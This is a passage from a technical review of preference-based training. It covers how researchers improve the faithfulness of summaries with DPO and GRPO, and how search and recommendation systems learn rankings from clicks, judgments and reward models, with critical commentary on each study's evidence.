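- SBERTScore finds the source sentence most similar in meaning to each summary sentence and averages the similarities.
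- SummaC uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and combines its verdicts on all pairs of source and summary sentences.

Each metric m casts a vote on summaries y₁ and y₂ of source x:

> vote = sign( score_m(y₁, x) − score_m(y₂, x) )

If both metrics rate the same summary as better, it becomes the chosen output. If they disagree, the researchers discard the pair. This filter removes 27% to 37% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. The method uses only which summary each metric ranks higher, so the researchers don't have to put the two scores on a common scale or weight them.

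Take the article about a council that voted six to five to postpone closing a library. Suppose beam search and greedy decoding produce these summaries:

- Beam search: "The council voted six to five to close the library."
- Greedy: "The council voted six to five to delay closing the library."

The decoding rule makes the beam-search summary the chosen output, so training favours the false version. The false summary would still be chosen if the rejected output were a high-temperature sample, as Choi and colleagues recommend. From that pair, the model would learn to avoid gibberish but not to distinguish closing from delaying.

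Now suppose SBERTScore gives the beam-search summary 0.88 and the greedy one 0.91, while SummaC gives them 0.35 and 0.80. (These scores are invented for illustration.) The greedy summary scores higher on both metrics, so it becomes the chosen output and training rewards the true summary. Had SBERTScore given the false beam-search summary 0.92, the metrics would have disagreed and the pair would have been discarded. This could easily happen because the two summaries use almost the same words.

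Ye and colleagues used BART, an older model with 406 million parameters, to compare the labelling methods on the BBC articles. BART's AlignScore before preference training was 61.9.

| Summaries in each pair | Similarity (0–100) | AlignScore with decoding-rule labels | AlignScore with metric labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two from beam search | 94.0 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Beam search and greedy | 82.6 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
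| Beam search and random sample | 34.9 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

The collapse on beam-search and greedy pairs disappears when the labels come from the metrics, so similarity alone cannot have caused it. With good labels, similar pairs were the most useful. The decoding rule achieved almost nothing on the top two beam-search candidates, probably because their average AlignScores were so close (61.9 and 61.5) that its labels were nearly random. For summaries, it may be better to improve the labels on the most similar pairs than to follow the advice from Razin and colleagues to delete them.

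The accuracy of the labels depends on whether the metrics make the same mistakes. If the two metrics are equally accurate, err independently and agree on 70% of pairs, each is right about 82% of the time, and the labels they agree on are right about 95% of the time. But both metrics compare the summary with the source one sentence at a time, so they are likely to miss some of the same errors, such as a claim that is false only when several sentences are read together. The true figure is therefore probably lower than 95%.

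The benefit varied a great deal between models:

| Model | AlignScore on BBC articles, before → after | AlignScore on Reddit posts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | 84.9 → 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 → 75.8 | 89.6 → 93.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 86.1 → 88.7 | 91.4 → 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 82.5 → 83.2 | 89.1 → 90.9 |

The two newer models, LLaMA and DeepSeek, gained less than three points on either dataset. One explanation is their age. Another is that BART and GPT-J had first learned from the datasets' human-written summaries, some of which contain unsupported details, while LLaMA and DeepSeek were only instructed to summarise. Much of the large gain on news may therefore come from unlearning the tendency to add unsupported details. Ye and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek also gained little because it writes out its reasoning before the summary. The metrics score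 only the summary, so training cannot directly correct errors in the reasoning.

Ablation tests give mixed support for the filter. Training on one metric alone sometimes made LLaMA's and DeepSeek's summaries less faithful, and using both metrics was usually safer. Discarding pairs on which the metrics disagreed raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and pair type, but lowered it by up to 1.9 points in the other five.

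### Corrupting accurate summaries

Another way to be sure which summary is worse is to damage a good one. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, do this for small models in the Qwen2.5 family, which suit organisations that cannot send documents to an outside provider. The chosen output is a reference summary of the source, and the rejected output is a corrupted copy:

1. A program finds the names, dates, numbers and other entities in the summary.
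2. A language model replaces them with close but false values, which creates contradictions with the source.
3. A language model then rewrites one or more sentences and slips in details that the source does not contain.

A summary of the library article might become "The council voted seven to four to delay closing the library until summer, after weeks of protests." To measure faithfulness, GPT-4o splits each summary into statements and checks them against the source. The score is the share of statements that the source supports.

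The amount of corruption mattered. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 0.73 without any corrupted summaries and 0.77 when the corrupted copies had false entities and one rewritten sentence. It scored only 0.71 with false entities alone, and the same when half or more of the sentences were rewritten. Lakara and colleagues explain that heavy rewriting changes the style, so the model learns to imitate the style of the chosen summaries instead of their accuracy. This agrees with the finding that BART learns more from similar pairs. The evidence is thin, though, because the best result has a standard deviation of 0.04, as large as the improvement.

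| Qwen2.5 model | Faithfulness before training | After supervised training | After DPO on corrupted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For models with 3 billion parameters or more, adding the corrupted summaries did not improve on training with the reference summaries alone. Larger models may rarely make mistakes as obvious as a swapped name, so training them to reject such mistakes may have little effect.

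The researchers also tested whether three rejected summaries per source would work better than one. They tried three methods: treating the rejected summaries as three separate pairs, averaging their log-ratios inside the DPO loss, and using a version of the Plackett-Luce model that ranks the chosen summary above all three without ordering the rest. On the 0.5B model, these methods scored 0.74, 0.74 and 0.73, against 0.77 for ordinary DPO. On the larger models, the gap was 0.02 or less.

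Lakara and colleagues conclude that "less is more", but their experiment changed both the number and the kind of rejected summaries. The extra ones were heavily rewritten, a kind that had already proved less useful. The result may show that bad examples dilute good ones, but it leaves open whether three lightly corrupted summaries would help.

The method also requires accurate reference summaries, and the CNN/Daily Mail highlights showed that published summaries are often inaccurate. Because a language model rewrites only the rejected summary, a policy can reduce its loss by learning to recognise that model's phrasing.

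### Revision guided by an error detector

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) build preference pairs by correcting the errors a model actually makes in its own drafts, rather than by planting errors in summaries. The input is a "brief hospital course" note, which medical staff write for other professionals. The output is a plain-language summary for the patient to take home as part of the discharge instructions. The notes come from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of de-identified hospital records.

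1. The model drafts a summary.
2. A detector marks words that the note does not support. One detector, MedCat, links medical terms in both texts to standard vocabularies and flags those that appear only in the summary. The other is a language model with detailed instructions for finding errors.
3. The model revises the marked passages, and the detector checks the new version. The cycle repeats until the detector finds nothing or the process reaches a set limit.
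4. The final revision becomes the chosen output and the first draft the rejected one.

The revision loop can also run every time someone requests a summary, but it is slow. DPO on the pairs is meant to produce a model that gets the summary right in a single pass.

Clinicians marked every hallucination without knowing which model had written each summary. Two of them annotated each text and then settled their disagreements. They also rated the summaries, apparently on a five-point scale. All rows except the last are for Llama-3.1-8B.

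| Method | Hallucinations | Consistency with the note | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 29 | 4.08 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| Supervised training on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 3.03 |
| Revision at the time of use | 22 | 4.13 | 4.48 | 4.53 | 3.95 |
| DPO on revised pairs | 15 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.05 | 3.90 |
| GPT-5, instructions only | 36 | 3.55 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.08 |

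Preference training roughly halved the number of hallucinations, while supervised training on summaries by real clinicians almost doubled it. Clinicians draw on more than the hospital-course note when they write discharge instructions, so their summaries contain facts that the note lacks. A model trained to produce those summaries from the note alone learns to make up such facts.

The detector was necessary: when the model revised its drafts without one, the clinicians found 31 hallucinations, two more than in the drafts produced with instructions alone.

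In the tuned model's summaries, unsupported content fell from 21 instances to 7, including a drop from 8 to 3 in unsupported medical conditions, but statements that contradicted the note stayed at 8. This may be partly because MedCat looks for medical terms that are missing from the note, so it is poorly suited to catching false statements about conditions the note does mention. However, revision with MedCat at the time of use left only one contradiction. The model could correct contradictions when it reread its draft against the note, but training on the corrected versions did not stop it from writing new ones.

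The paper gives hallucination counts but not the number of summaries tested, so readers cannot calculate a rate per patient. If the errors were independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 29 against 15 about one time in 20. The row for DPO reports the better of two detectors' results, which makes DPO look slightly better than it should. Hallucinations fell by a similar amount for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, from 26 to 13, but only from 15 to 13 for Google's Gemma-3-4B. A single clinician counted the errors for those two models.

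### Scoring faithfulness alongside other qualities

A summary can avoid errors by saying very little, so some developers give feedback on several qualities. Song and colleagues built FeedSum, a dataset of about 125,000 summaries with separate scores for faithfulness, *completeness* (whether the summary includes the key facts) and *conciseness* (whether it leaves out the rest). Thirteen models summarised documents from seven fields, including news, medical research and meetings, and a language model scored the summaries.

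One study compared four kinds of feedback by training Llama-3-8B with DPO on 92,000 preference pairs from each. The most detailed kind checked whether each sentence in a summary was accurate and whether the summary included each key fact.

| Feedback used for training | Correlation with human scores | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
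| One overall score, from an 8B judge | 0.358 | 0.836 | 0.594 | 0.453 |
| One overall score, from a 70B judge | 0.470 | 0.878 | 0.595 | 0.514 |
| Three scores, from a 70B judge | 0.589 | 0.889 | 0.581 | 0.516 |
| Sentence and key-fact checks, from a 70B judge | 0.649 | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

Overall scores from a weak judge made the model less faithful, as general human preferences sometimes do. With the most detailed feedback, the 8B model matched the faithfulness of an untuned Llama-3-70B. Better labels are one likely cause, but the pairs were also harder. Older summarisers such as BART, whose style a model could learn to recognise, produced 81% of the rejected summaries with three coarse scores but only 31% with the detailed checks.

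To label a pair, the researchers average the three scores. A summary qualifies as chosen if its average is at least 80%, and as rejected if its average is at least 20 points below the chosen one's. This rule can teach the model to prefer the less faithful summary. For example, a summary that scores 70% for faithfulness and 90% for each of the other qualities averages 83%. It would be chosen over an entirely faithful summary that scores 50% for completeness and 30% for conciseness, which averages 60%. Faithfulness still rose in the experiment, so such pairs were evidently too rare to outweigh the rest.

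The same issue arises in reinforcement learning. Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, train a model to summarise conversations between several people, where a common error is to attribute a statement or a promise to the wrong speaker. The model first learns to reason through a dialogue by imitating a larger model. GRPO then compares groups of sampled summaries using this reward:

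> reward = 1 × BERTScore + 0.5 × ROUGE + 0.3 × length + 1 × principles

BERTScore measures how similar a summary is in meaning to a human-written one, and ROUGE measures how similar it is in wording. The length term favours summaries about as long as the human-written one. For the last term, a reward model scores the summary against four written principles: coverage of key information (40%), understanding of what speakers imply (30%), faithfulness (20%) and conciseness (10%).

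If all the terms use the same scale, faithfulness makes up about 7% of the reward (20% of a term that is 36% of the total). The principle on implied meaning also penalises fabrication, which gives faithfulness some indirect influence. Even so, a summary that covers everything and invents one detail could easily outscore a cautious summary that misses a point. Gated rewards, which give no credit for other qualities until a summary passes an accuracy check, would prevent this.

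Mei and colleagues report clear gains in faithfulness on SAMSum, a set of short English chats, with ROUGE and BERTScore results similar to those of strong baselines. For CSDS, a Chinese dataset with longer conversations, they claim only stable semantic consistency. They measure faithfulness as the share of claims that an automatic detector marks as supported by the dialogue.

### Are the tests independent of the training?

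Most of these results use automatic metrics to evaluate models that were trained with other automatic metrics. Ye and colleagues train with SBERTScore and SummaC and test with AlignScore and FactCC. SummaC and both test metrics rely on models that predict whether one text follows from another, so a policy that had learned to score well on SummaC without being faithful might also score well on the test metrics.

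Their own experiments partly test this. If AlignScore rose mainly because it resembles SummaC, then training on SummaC alone should beat training on SBERTScore alone, since SBERTScore only measures similarity of meaning. It did so in 8 of 16 comparisons, no more often than expected by chance. When asked to look for specific kinds of error, ChatGPT also found more error-free summaries after training.

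A subtler form of circularity is still possible, because a summary can score well on all these metrics by copying. A sentence copied from the source gets a perfect SBERTScore and should also do well on AlignScore. Choi and colleagues measured copying and found that it rose with faithfulness, but Ye and colleagues do not report copying.

Choi and colleagues also asked ten students to judge 100 pairs of Reddit summaries, one from their decoding-contrast model and one from a model trained with DPO on human preferences. They chose 50 pairs in which their own model's summary had a clearly higher AlignScore and 50 in which the other model's did. The students preferred the summary with the higher AlignScore in 69 of the 100 pairs, so AlignScore is informative but far from reliable on a single summary. They found inconsistencies with the post in 54 of the decoding-contrast model's summaries and 61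 of the other model's, a difference small enough to be chance. Because the researchers used AlignScore to select the pairs, these figures do not measure how often either model errs in general.

The clinical study is less open to this objection because a detector supplied the training signal and blinded clinicians counted the errors. An automatic test based on MedCat would probably have detected the fall in unsupported terms but missed many of the eight contradictions.

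### When the more faithful summary is less liked

Ye and colleagues used ChatGPT to compare the overall quality of summaries of 500 documents from each dataset. On Reddit posts, it chose RLHF models' summaries over theirs in 57% to 61% of comparisons, depending on the model. It also favoured the models from before preference training in seven of eight tests. It did so even though the prompt instructed it to choose the more faithful summary if neither was good. The decoding-contrast method did better with GPT-3.5 as the judge, winning 47% of comparisons against a model trained with DPO on human preferences when both used beam search, and 50% when both used greedy decoding.

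One reply is that overall judgments give accuracy too little weight, as Hosking and colleagues found with crowdworkers. In the clinicians' ratings, for example, GPT-5's summaries averaged 4.27 over the four qualities and those of the preference-tuned Llama model averaged 4.16, although GPT-5's contained more than twice as many hallucinations. The clinicians had the note and had looked for errors. They marked GPT-5 down heavily for consistency, but its better prose and relevance offset this in the average.

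That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, however. ChatGPT's stated reason for preferring the other summaries was that they contained more detail, and Ye and colleagues accept that their models reduce the risk of error partly by leaving out details, which a reader may have wanted. A summary that says only "The council discussed the library" is faithful to the article but almost useless. Lakara and colleagues found that longer summaries tend to be less faithful, so their main measure for comparing models is the average of faithfulness and completeness. DPO on corrupted pairs raised the 0.5B model's score on this measure from 0.62 to 0.65.

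Some experiments improved accuracy without making the summaries worse in other ways. The most detailed FeedSum feedback raised completeness and conciseness along with faithfulness, and the clinical model became more coherent and relevant than with instructions alone. Both methods also rewarded including the right information. FeedSum scores completeness directly, and the clinical revision prompt includes an instruction to add any important facts missing from the draft. SBERTScore and SummaC check only the content that a summary includes, so training on them does not penalise a model for leaving out a patient's new medication.

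## Learning search rankings from clicks and judgments

Search engines learned from pairwise preferences well before language models did. Hiring people to compare web pages is slow and expensive, but a search engine can log which results it showed and which the user clicked. *Optimizing search engines using clickthrough data* (Joachims, 2002) describes how to turn such a log into preference pairs and train a ranker on them.

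### Preference pairs from clicks

Suppose someone searches for news about a library closure, skips results 1 and 2, and clicks result 3. If people read a list from the top, this user has probably seen the first two results and found the third more promising. The click therefore yields two preference pairs, 3 over 1 and 3 over 2, but none involving result 4, which the user may not have seen.

This is more careful than counting each click as a vote for a page and each missing click as a vote against it, which would penalise pages far down the list whenever people didn't scroll that far.

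In these pairs, the chosen page always started below the rejected one, so a ranker could satisfy every pair by reversing the old list. A user who clicks the top result and leaves satisfied produces no pair that favours the old order. Developers have to rule out the reversed list, for example by adding pairs from other sources or by limiting how far the new ranking can depart from the old one.

Joachims trained the ranker with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Each page gets a score s, which is a weighted sum of its features for the query. The loss for a pair is

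> loss = max(0, 1 − (s(chosen) − s(rejected)))

plus a penalty on large weights. This is a close relative of the reward-model loss, since both depend only on the difference between two scores. With scores of 1.2 for the chosen page and 0.4 for the rejected one, this loss is 0.2 and the reward-model loss is 0.37. With the labels reversed, they are 1.8 and 1.17. The main difference is that the older loss drops to exactly zero once the chosen page leads by a full point, while the reward-model loss keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.

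The aim is to put as many pairs as possible in the right order. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, is the number of pairs they order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Four results make six pairs, so a single pair in the wrong order gives a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Training cannot directly minimise the number of wrong pairs, because that number changes in jumps rather than smoothly. Training minimises the loss above instead. That loss is at least 1 for every pair in the wrong order, so the number of wrong pairs can never exceed its sum.

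Joachims tested the method on a meta-search engine, which merges results from other search engines. The offline training set contained 112 queries collected over a month, according to a 2017 presentation by Cunningham, also titled *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*. Joachims reports that the system could adapt to a particular group of users and outperform Google after a couple of hundred training examples. The comparison was with Google in 2002, and tailoring results to one group is easier than serving everyone. The method still became widely used, according to a 2015 blog review also titled *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*.

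### Position bias and its correction

Pairs from skipped results use only part of the log. A search engine with many users can also compare how often people click each page, but those rates depend on where the page appeared. Users tend to click what is near the top, partly because they never see the rest. The usual correction starts from a simple model:

> P(click) = P(seen) × P(click if seen)

The last term is the one that should decide the ranking, and dividing the click rate by the chance that users saw the page recovers it. Take two pages about the library, with A at the top of the list and B further down:

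| Page | Searches in which users see it | Searches in which users click it | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 27% | 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.3 |
| B | 30% | 18% | 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6 |

A gets three clicks for every two on B. After correcting for how often each is seen, B is twice as attractive as A, so the order reverses. Training can apply the same correction by weighting each click by 1/P(seen), so that a click on A counts 1.1 times and a click on B counts 3.3 times.

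The larger weight also magnifies random error. After 1,000 searches, the standard error is about 0.016 for A's corrected value and 0.041 for B's. If users saw a page in only 1% of searches, each click on it would count 100 times, and a few stray clicks could move it to the top of the ranking. A page that nobody has seen has no corrected value.

### When the viewing probabilities are wrong

A search engine can log clicks, but it has to estimate how often users see each result. Suppose it estimates that users see page B in 30% of searches. If they actually see it in 60%, B's corrected value should be 0.3, the same as page A's. If they see it more often than that, A is the better page, and the correction has replaced the right order with the wrong one. An error can change the order only if it misjudges one position relative to another, because doubling every corrected value leaves the order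 unchanged.

Swapping results at random is a direct way to measure the effect of position, since the same page then collects clicks in several places. It also means showing some users a worse list. The alternative is to model how people browse, as Yan and Li (2025) do in *ReAlign*, a system for ordering recommendations and advertisements. They assume that a user moves down the list and may leave after any item. If h(j) is the chance of leaving at position j, the chance of reaching position t is

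> p(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1))

The value of a list is the sum of each item's value once seen, multiplied by the chance that the user reaches it. Suppose a user always sees the first item and has a 30% chance of reaching the second. With the corrected values above (0.3 for A and 0.6 for B), the order A, B is worth 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the order B, A is worth 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.69.

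On KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, the full system reached 0.8551 on NDCG, a ranking score between 0 and 1 that gives the top positions more weight. When Yan and Li replaced the browsing model with equal viewing probabilities at every position, the score fell to 0.8341. Merging watch time, likes, follows and comments into a single prediction lowered it less, to 0.8487.

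Their second dataset, search advertisements from the classifieds site Avito, shows how unreliable the estimates can be. It does not record where users stopped looking, so Yan and Li treat the last ad that a user clicked as the last one seen. Users who read to the end but did not click the bottom ad are not counted as having seen it, which means that everyone who sees it appears to click it.

Even with perfect viewing probabilities, click rates have a more basic problem, which is that users click after reading only a title and perhaps a line of text. If A's title says that the library is closing and B's says that the council postponed the decision, the corrected click rate measures which title attracts more readers rather than which page is more useful. Clickbait titles can therefore earn high click rates for poor pages.

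### DPO for retrieval

Developers can use DPO for search with one change. In text generation, the loss compares the probabilities of two whole outputs. A search engine that selects existing documents has no such probabilities, but it usually has a similarity score, Sim(q, c), for each query q and candidate document c. These scores define a probability for each candidate:

> π(c) = exp(Sim(q, c)) / (sum of exp(Sim(q, c′)) over all candidates c′)

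The sum is the same for both documents in a pair, so it cancels in the DPO loss and only similarities remain:

> loss = −log σ( β × (gap now − gap before) )

Here the gap is the chosen document's similarity minus the rejected document's, and "before" refers to the reference model. If the chosen document starts at 0.62 and the rejected one at 0.66, the gap is −0.04. If training then moves them to 0.66 and 0.60, the gap becomes 0.06, an improvement of 0.10.

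Lu, Emond and colleagues (2025) use this loss in *Lean Finder*, a search engine for mathematicians. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and its main library, mathlib, holds over 230,000 theorems and 110,000 definitions. A user might ask in plain English whether two algebraic elements have the same minimal polynomial, and the engine has to find the theorem that answers the question.

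The starting point was a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on Lean proofs. The researchers first trained it on 1.4 million pairs of queries and Lean statements, most of them with queries that GPT-4o had written. They then put the engine online and assembled 1,154 preference triplets, each with a query, a chosen statement and a rejected one. These came from three places:

- Users voted individual results up or down, and each upvoted statement formed a pair with each downvoted one.
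- Users compared the results of Lean Finder and an older engine, Lean Search, without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then picked out helpful and unhelpful statements in a way that respected the user's choice.
- GPT-4o judged results for real questions from a Lean discussion forum, where nobody had voted.

To check the AI judge, Lu and colleagues gave it 100 comparisons that users had already judged. It agreed with the user in 58 of the 63 cases with a clear winner, but in only 15 of the 37 cases where the user had called a tie or rejected both lists. It tended to pick a winner anyway and give far-fetched reasons. Lu and colleagues consider this harmless because they discard cases where both lists are bad, but they keep ties. GPT-4o also labels the forum questions, where no user has said whether any result is good.

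Five experienced Lean users then judged five anonymous systems on 128 questions from GitHub and named the best three for each, with ties allowed. The table compares Lean Finder with and without the DPO step. The lower rows give the share of test queries for which the correct statement came first.

| Measure | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Among the users' best three systems | 76.7% | 81.6% |
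| Ranked best | 132 ballots | 139 ballots |
| Correct statement first: theorems in plain English | 66.9% | 64.2% |
| Correct statement first: simulated user questions | 58.1% | 54.4% |
| Correct statement first: unfinished proofs with a description of the next step | 27.7% | 24.6% |

The 81.6% figure is not a head-to-head win rate. The vote counts imply about 283 valid ballots, and users ranked Lean Finder first, alone or tied, on about half of them. Lean Search and GPT-4o each came first on about a quarter. Lean Finder is clearly better than those two, but the effect of preference training is less certain. With it, Lean Finder placed in the top three on 14 more ballots and first on 7 more, but the ballots came from only five people, so the gain could be chance.

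Lu and colleagues regard the drop in retrieval scores as small and acceptable, given that users prefer the results. The two findings are compatible because each test query has a single correct answer, while a real user may find a related theorem just as useful. DPO widens the gap between two documents without accounting for the rest of the library, so the researchers kept training on the original query-statement pairs at the same time. Without this, retrieval scores might have fallen further.

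The published loss also has a weakness, which is that it weights nearly all pairs alike, whereas DPO normally concentrates on pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. The similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, and β is 0.1, so the quantity inside σ stays between −0.4 and 0.4, and the weight on a pair stays between 0.40 and 0.60. If training used the formula exactly as printed, a larger β might have made better use of the small dataset.

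Lean checks proofs automatically, so search results can also be tested without relying on human judgments. When Lu and colleagues supplied Lean Finder's results to automatic theorem provers, success rates mostly stayed about the same. The largest gain was for DeepSeek's prover on a set of undergraduate problems, from 14.5% to 18.3%. Another prover, REALProver, fell from 23.7% to 23.1% on the same set. People may benefit more than these provers, but the users in the study only judged which results looked likely to help and did not write the proofs.

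### Where the rejected results come from

A ranker learns little from a rejected result that is obviously wrong. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, note that DPO-trained recommenders often draw their rejected items at random from the catalogue. A model that recommends toys soon learns to tell a board game from a random bath duck, and then learns almost nothing more from such pairs. Taking the rejected items from the reference model helps, but that model stays frozen while the policy improves, so its items become less useful for training.

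They use GRPO instead, so the wrong items are the current model's own mistakes. For each user, the model generates 16 different items by beam search. The item that the user actually chose next gets a reward of 1, and the others get a penalty that grows with the model's confidence in them:

> penalty for a wrong item at rank k = (1 / log(k + 1)) / (sum of the same quantity over all wrong items in the group)

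With four items and the right one in third place, the rewards are −0.49, −0.31, +1 and −0.21. A rule that gave 1 to the right item and 0 to the rest would give the three wrong items the same reward. It would also provide no signal when the right item is missing from the group, because every reward would be the same.

Tan and colleagues report relative improvements over earlier methods: 27% on Amazon toys, 12% on Amazon industrial supplies and 9% on the review site Yelp. All three tests count one item per user as correct. Users never saw most of the catalogue, so they would probably have liked some of the "wrong" items, and the penalty is heaviest on those to which the model assigns the highest probability.

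Preferences can also improve the data that a search engine learns from. *Aligning Web Query Generation with Ranking Objectives via Direct Preference Optimization* (Coelho, Martins and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write queries for web pages, so that each page and its query can serve as a training example. The model writes five queries per page, an existing ranker scores how well each query fits the page, and DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse queries. In another version, GPT-3.5 picks the best and worst of the five instead.

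DPO made the queries look more like real searches. A full question about adjusting the idle on a particular pickup truck became "Adjusting idle on 2003 Toyota Tacoma". A standard filter discards a query if the page it was generated from is not in the top 100 results. The filter kept 62% of 250,000 queries before DPO and 92% afterwards.

The researchers then trained a search model on each filtered set and tested it on MS MARCO, a standard web-search benchmark. Mean reciprocal rank, in which a query scores 1 if the right page comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, rose from 0.16 with the set filtered before DPO to 0.26 with the set filtered after. Part of the gain may come from the amount of data, because the filter left 156,000 training examples before DPO and 231,000 after.

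### Learning from a whole ordering

Pairwise losses count every misplaced pair equally, although mistakes near the top of the ranking matter more to users. NDCG, the score that Yan and Li report, accounts for this by dividing the value of each result by log₂(1 + rank). The divisor is 1 for the top result, 1.58 for the second and 3.46 for the tenth. The discounted values are then added up and divided by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

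Suppose a list contains one useful page. Moving it from second place to first raises NDCG from 0.63 to 1, a gain of 0.37. Moving it from tenth to ninth adds only 0.012. Each move corrects one pair, but the first raises NDCG about 30 times as much. A developer can account for this in a pairwise loss by weighting each pair by how much swapping it would change NDCG. Yan and Li mention an advertising system that applies such weights to DPO.

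A listwise loss learns from the complete order at once. The simplest version uses the Plackett-Luce model and makes the observed ordering more probable:

> loss = −log P(first pick) − log P(second pick among the rest) − …

In the earlier example with three pages, the two picks had probabilities of 0.58 and 0.62, so the loss is 0.543 + 0.474 = 1.017. The loss compares the top page with every other page on the list but the second page only with those below it, so it puts some emphasis on the top even without explicit weights. Developers can add weights if they want more.

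Yan and Li apply the idea to whole lists instead of items. For each user, they collect a pool of alternative orderings and score each one with a reward model. One part of their loss pushes the generator's probabilities for these lists towards the distribution that the scores imply. The other part contrasts the highest-scoring list with all the rest, then does the same for the next, and so on down the pool. The contrasts are sharper where the reward scores differ more.

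Using both parts of the listwise loss gave an NDCG of 0.8551 on KuaiRand, compared with 0.8544 and 0.8530 for each part alone. Gaps this small could disappear in a repeat run. A generator that only imitated the logged lists scored 0.8305, so training on the reward model's scores at all mattered more than the exact form of the loss.

### Whether to keep a reward model

Commercial systems differ on whether to keep a reward model. Yan and Li, of the personal-finance company Credit Karma, keep one because a log records how a user responded to only one ordering. Ten items can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and a reward model can estimate the value of the orderings nobody saw. They use it only during training. When a user arrives, the generator builds the list one item at a time, which is faster than generating many lists and scoring each.

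The trained generator also did slightly better than the reward model used to train it. It reached an NDCG of 0.8551, compared with 0.8523 for using the reward model to choose the best of a fixed set of orderings, and 0.8450 for the best earlier method. The system fits logged behaviour better than its competitors, but Yan and Li ran no live test, so they did not measure whether users would behave differently if they saw its lists.

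Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OneSearch-V2*, went the other way. Their system runs product search in Kuaishou's online shop. It describes each product with a sequence of five codes, from a broad category down to fine detail, and generates these codes directly from the query and the user's history. The original OneSearch had a separate reward model, and Chen and colleagues give three reasons for dropping it:

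- It learned from a small sample of users, whose behaviour only approximated everyone's.
- The generator could exploit its errors, and it reinforced the narrow preferences in old logs.
- Its periodic updates came too slowly for new queries and changing tastes.

The new reward adds three numbers for each product: a relevance grade from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (excellent), an adjusted click rate between 0 and 1, and a bonus if this user clicked or bought it. The paper lists the bonus as 3 for a purchase and 4 for a click, but also explains that purchases deserve more, so the two values are probably swapped.

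The log contains no reactions to products the user was never shown, so the system still relies on the relevance grade and click rate as estimates for most of what it generates. The relevance grade comes from a separate system that Kuaishou already had. Under either reading of the bonuses, and before counting the click-rate term, an irrelevant product that the user clicked scores at least as high as an excellent match that the user ignored.

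Preference training has two stages. The first applies listwise DPO to real search logs, and the second uses a modified form of GRPO to optimise the new reward. Ordinary GRPO gives all five codes of a product the same credit. The modified version assigns credit to each code separately and reduces the training signal for later codes when earlier ones are wrong, because the details of a product matter little if it is the wrong kind of product.

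The offline test used a day of searches with 30,000 clicks and 7,229 orders. The figures are the share of these clicks and orders for which the right product was among the ten generated.

| Training | Orders | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Original OneSearch | 20.46% | 22.31% |
| New supervised training, no preference stage | 22.14% | 24.71% |
| … then the original reward system | 22.21% | 25.38% |
| … then GRPO with the new reward | 22.48% | 24.81% |
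| … then modified GRPO with the new reward | 22.65% | 24.98% |
| … then listwise DPO and modified GRPO (OneSearch-V2) | 23.14% | 25.68% |

More than half of the total gain came before any preference training. In a direct comparison, the original reward system predicted clicks better and the new system predicted purchases better. The new system was better at both only after listwise DPO was added, so the table does not show that dropping the reward model caused the improvement.

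Chen and colleagues also tested each version live with real shoppers, alongside the original system. They report that all the differences below, which are relative to that system, are statistically significant.

| Measure | Without the new preference training | Full OneSearch-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate per product shown | +2.59% | +3.98% |
| Click rate per results page | +1.42% | +1.17% |
| Purchase rate per results page | +2.21% | +2.90% |
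| Buyers | +1.50% | +2.07% |
| Orders | +1.57% | +2.11% |

Preference training seems to have added about half a percentage point to buyers and orders. The page click rate rose slightly less with it than without it. People who clicked may have clicked on more products, without a larger share of searches leading to a click.

Purchases are better evidence than clicks, because a buyer has at least read the product page and paid. But buyers only learn whether the description was accurate on delivery, so Chen and colleagues had people inspect the results for 200 queries. The share of good pages rose by 1.37% and relevance by 1.65%. On 200 pages, 1.37% is about three pages, so this is weak evidence that quality improved, though it suggests that the extra sales didn't come from less relevant results.

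The paper also shows how easily the meaning of a reward can change. During a shopping festival, Kuaishou wanted to help new merchants, so the team added 1 to the relevance grade of their products. Those products moved up, which Chen and colleagues present as a sign of flexibility. But a product graded as a mismatch now received the reward of a related one, for a reason that had nothing to do with the query, and shoppers could not tell this from the results.

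### How publishers adapt

Rankers change the pages they rank, because publishers study what does well and copy it. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulate this with language models in place of publishers. The simulation covers six fields, including retail, news and debate, with 20 queries in each and five to ten pages per query. Each of its 20 rounds has the same steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the pages for each query five times in shuffled order, and the researchers average the ranks.
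2. A simple statistical model looks at 25 features of the pages, such as length, readability, quotations and citations. It finds the five that best separate the top tenth from the rest.
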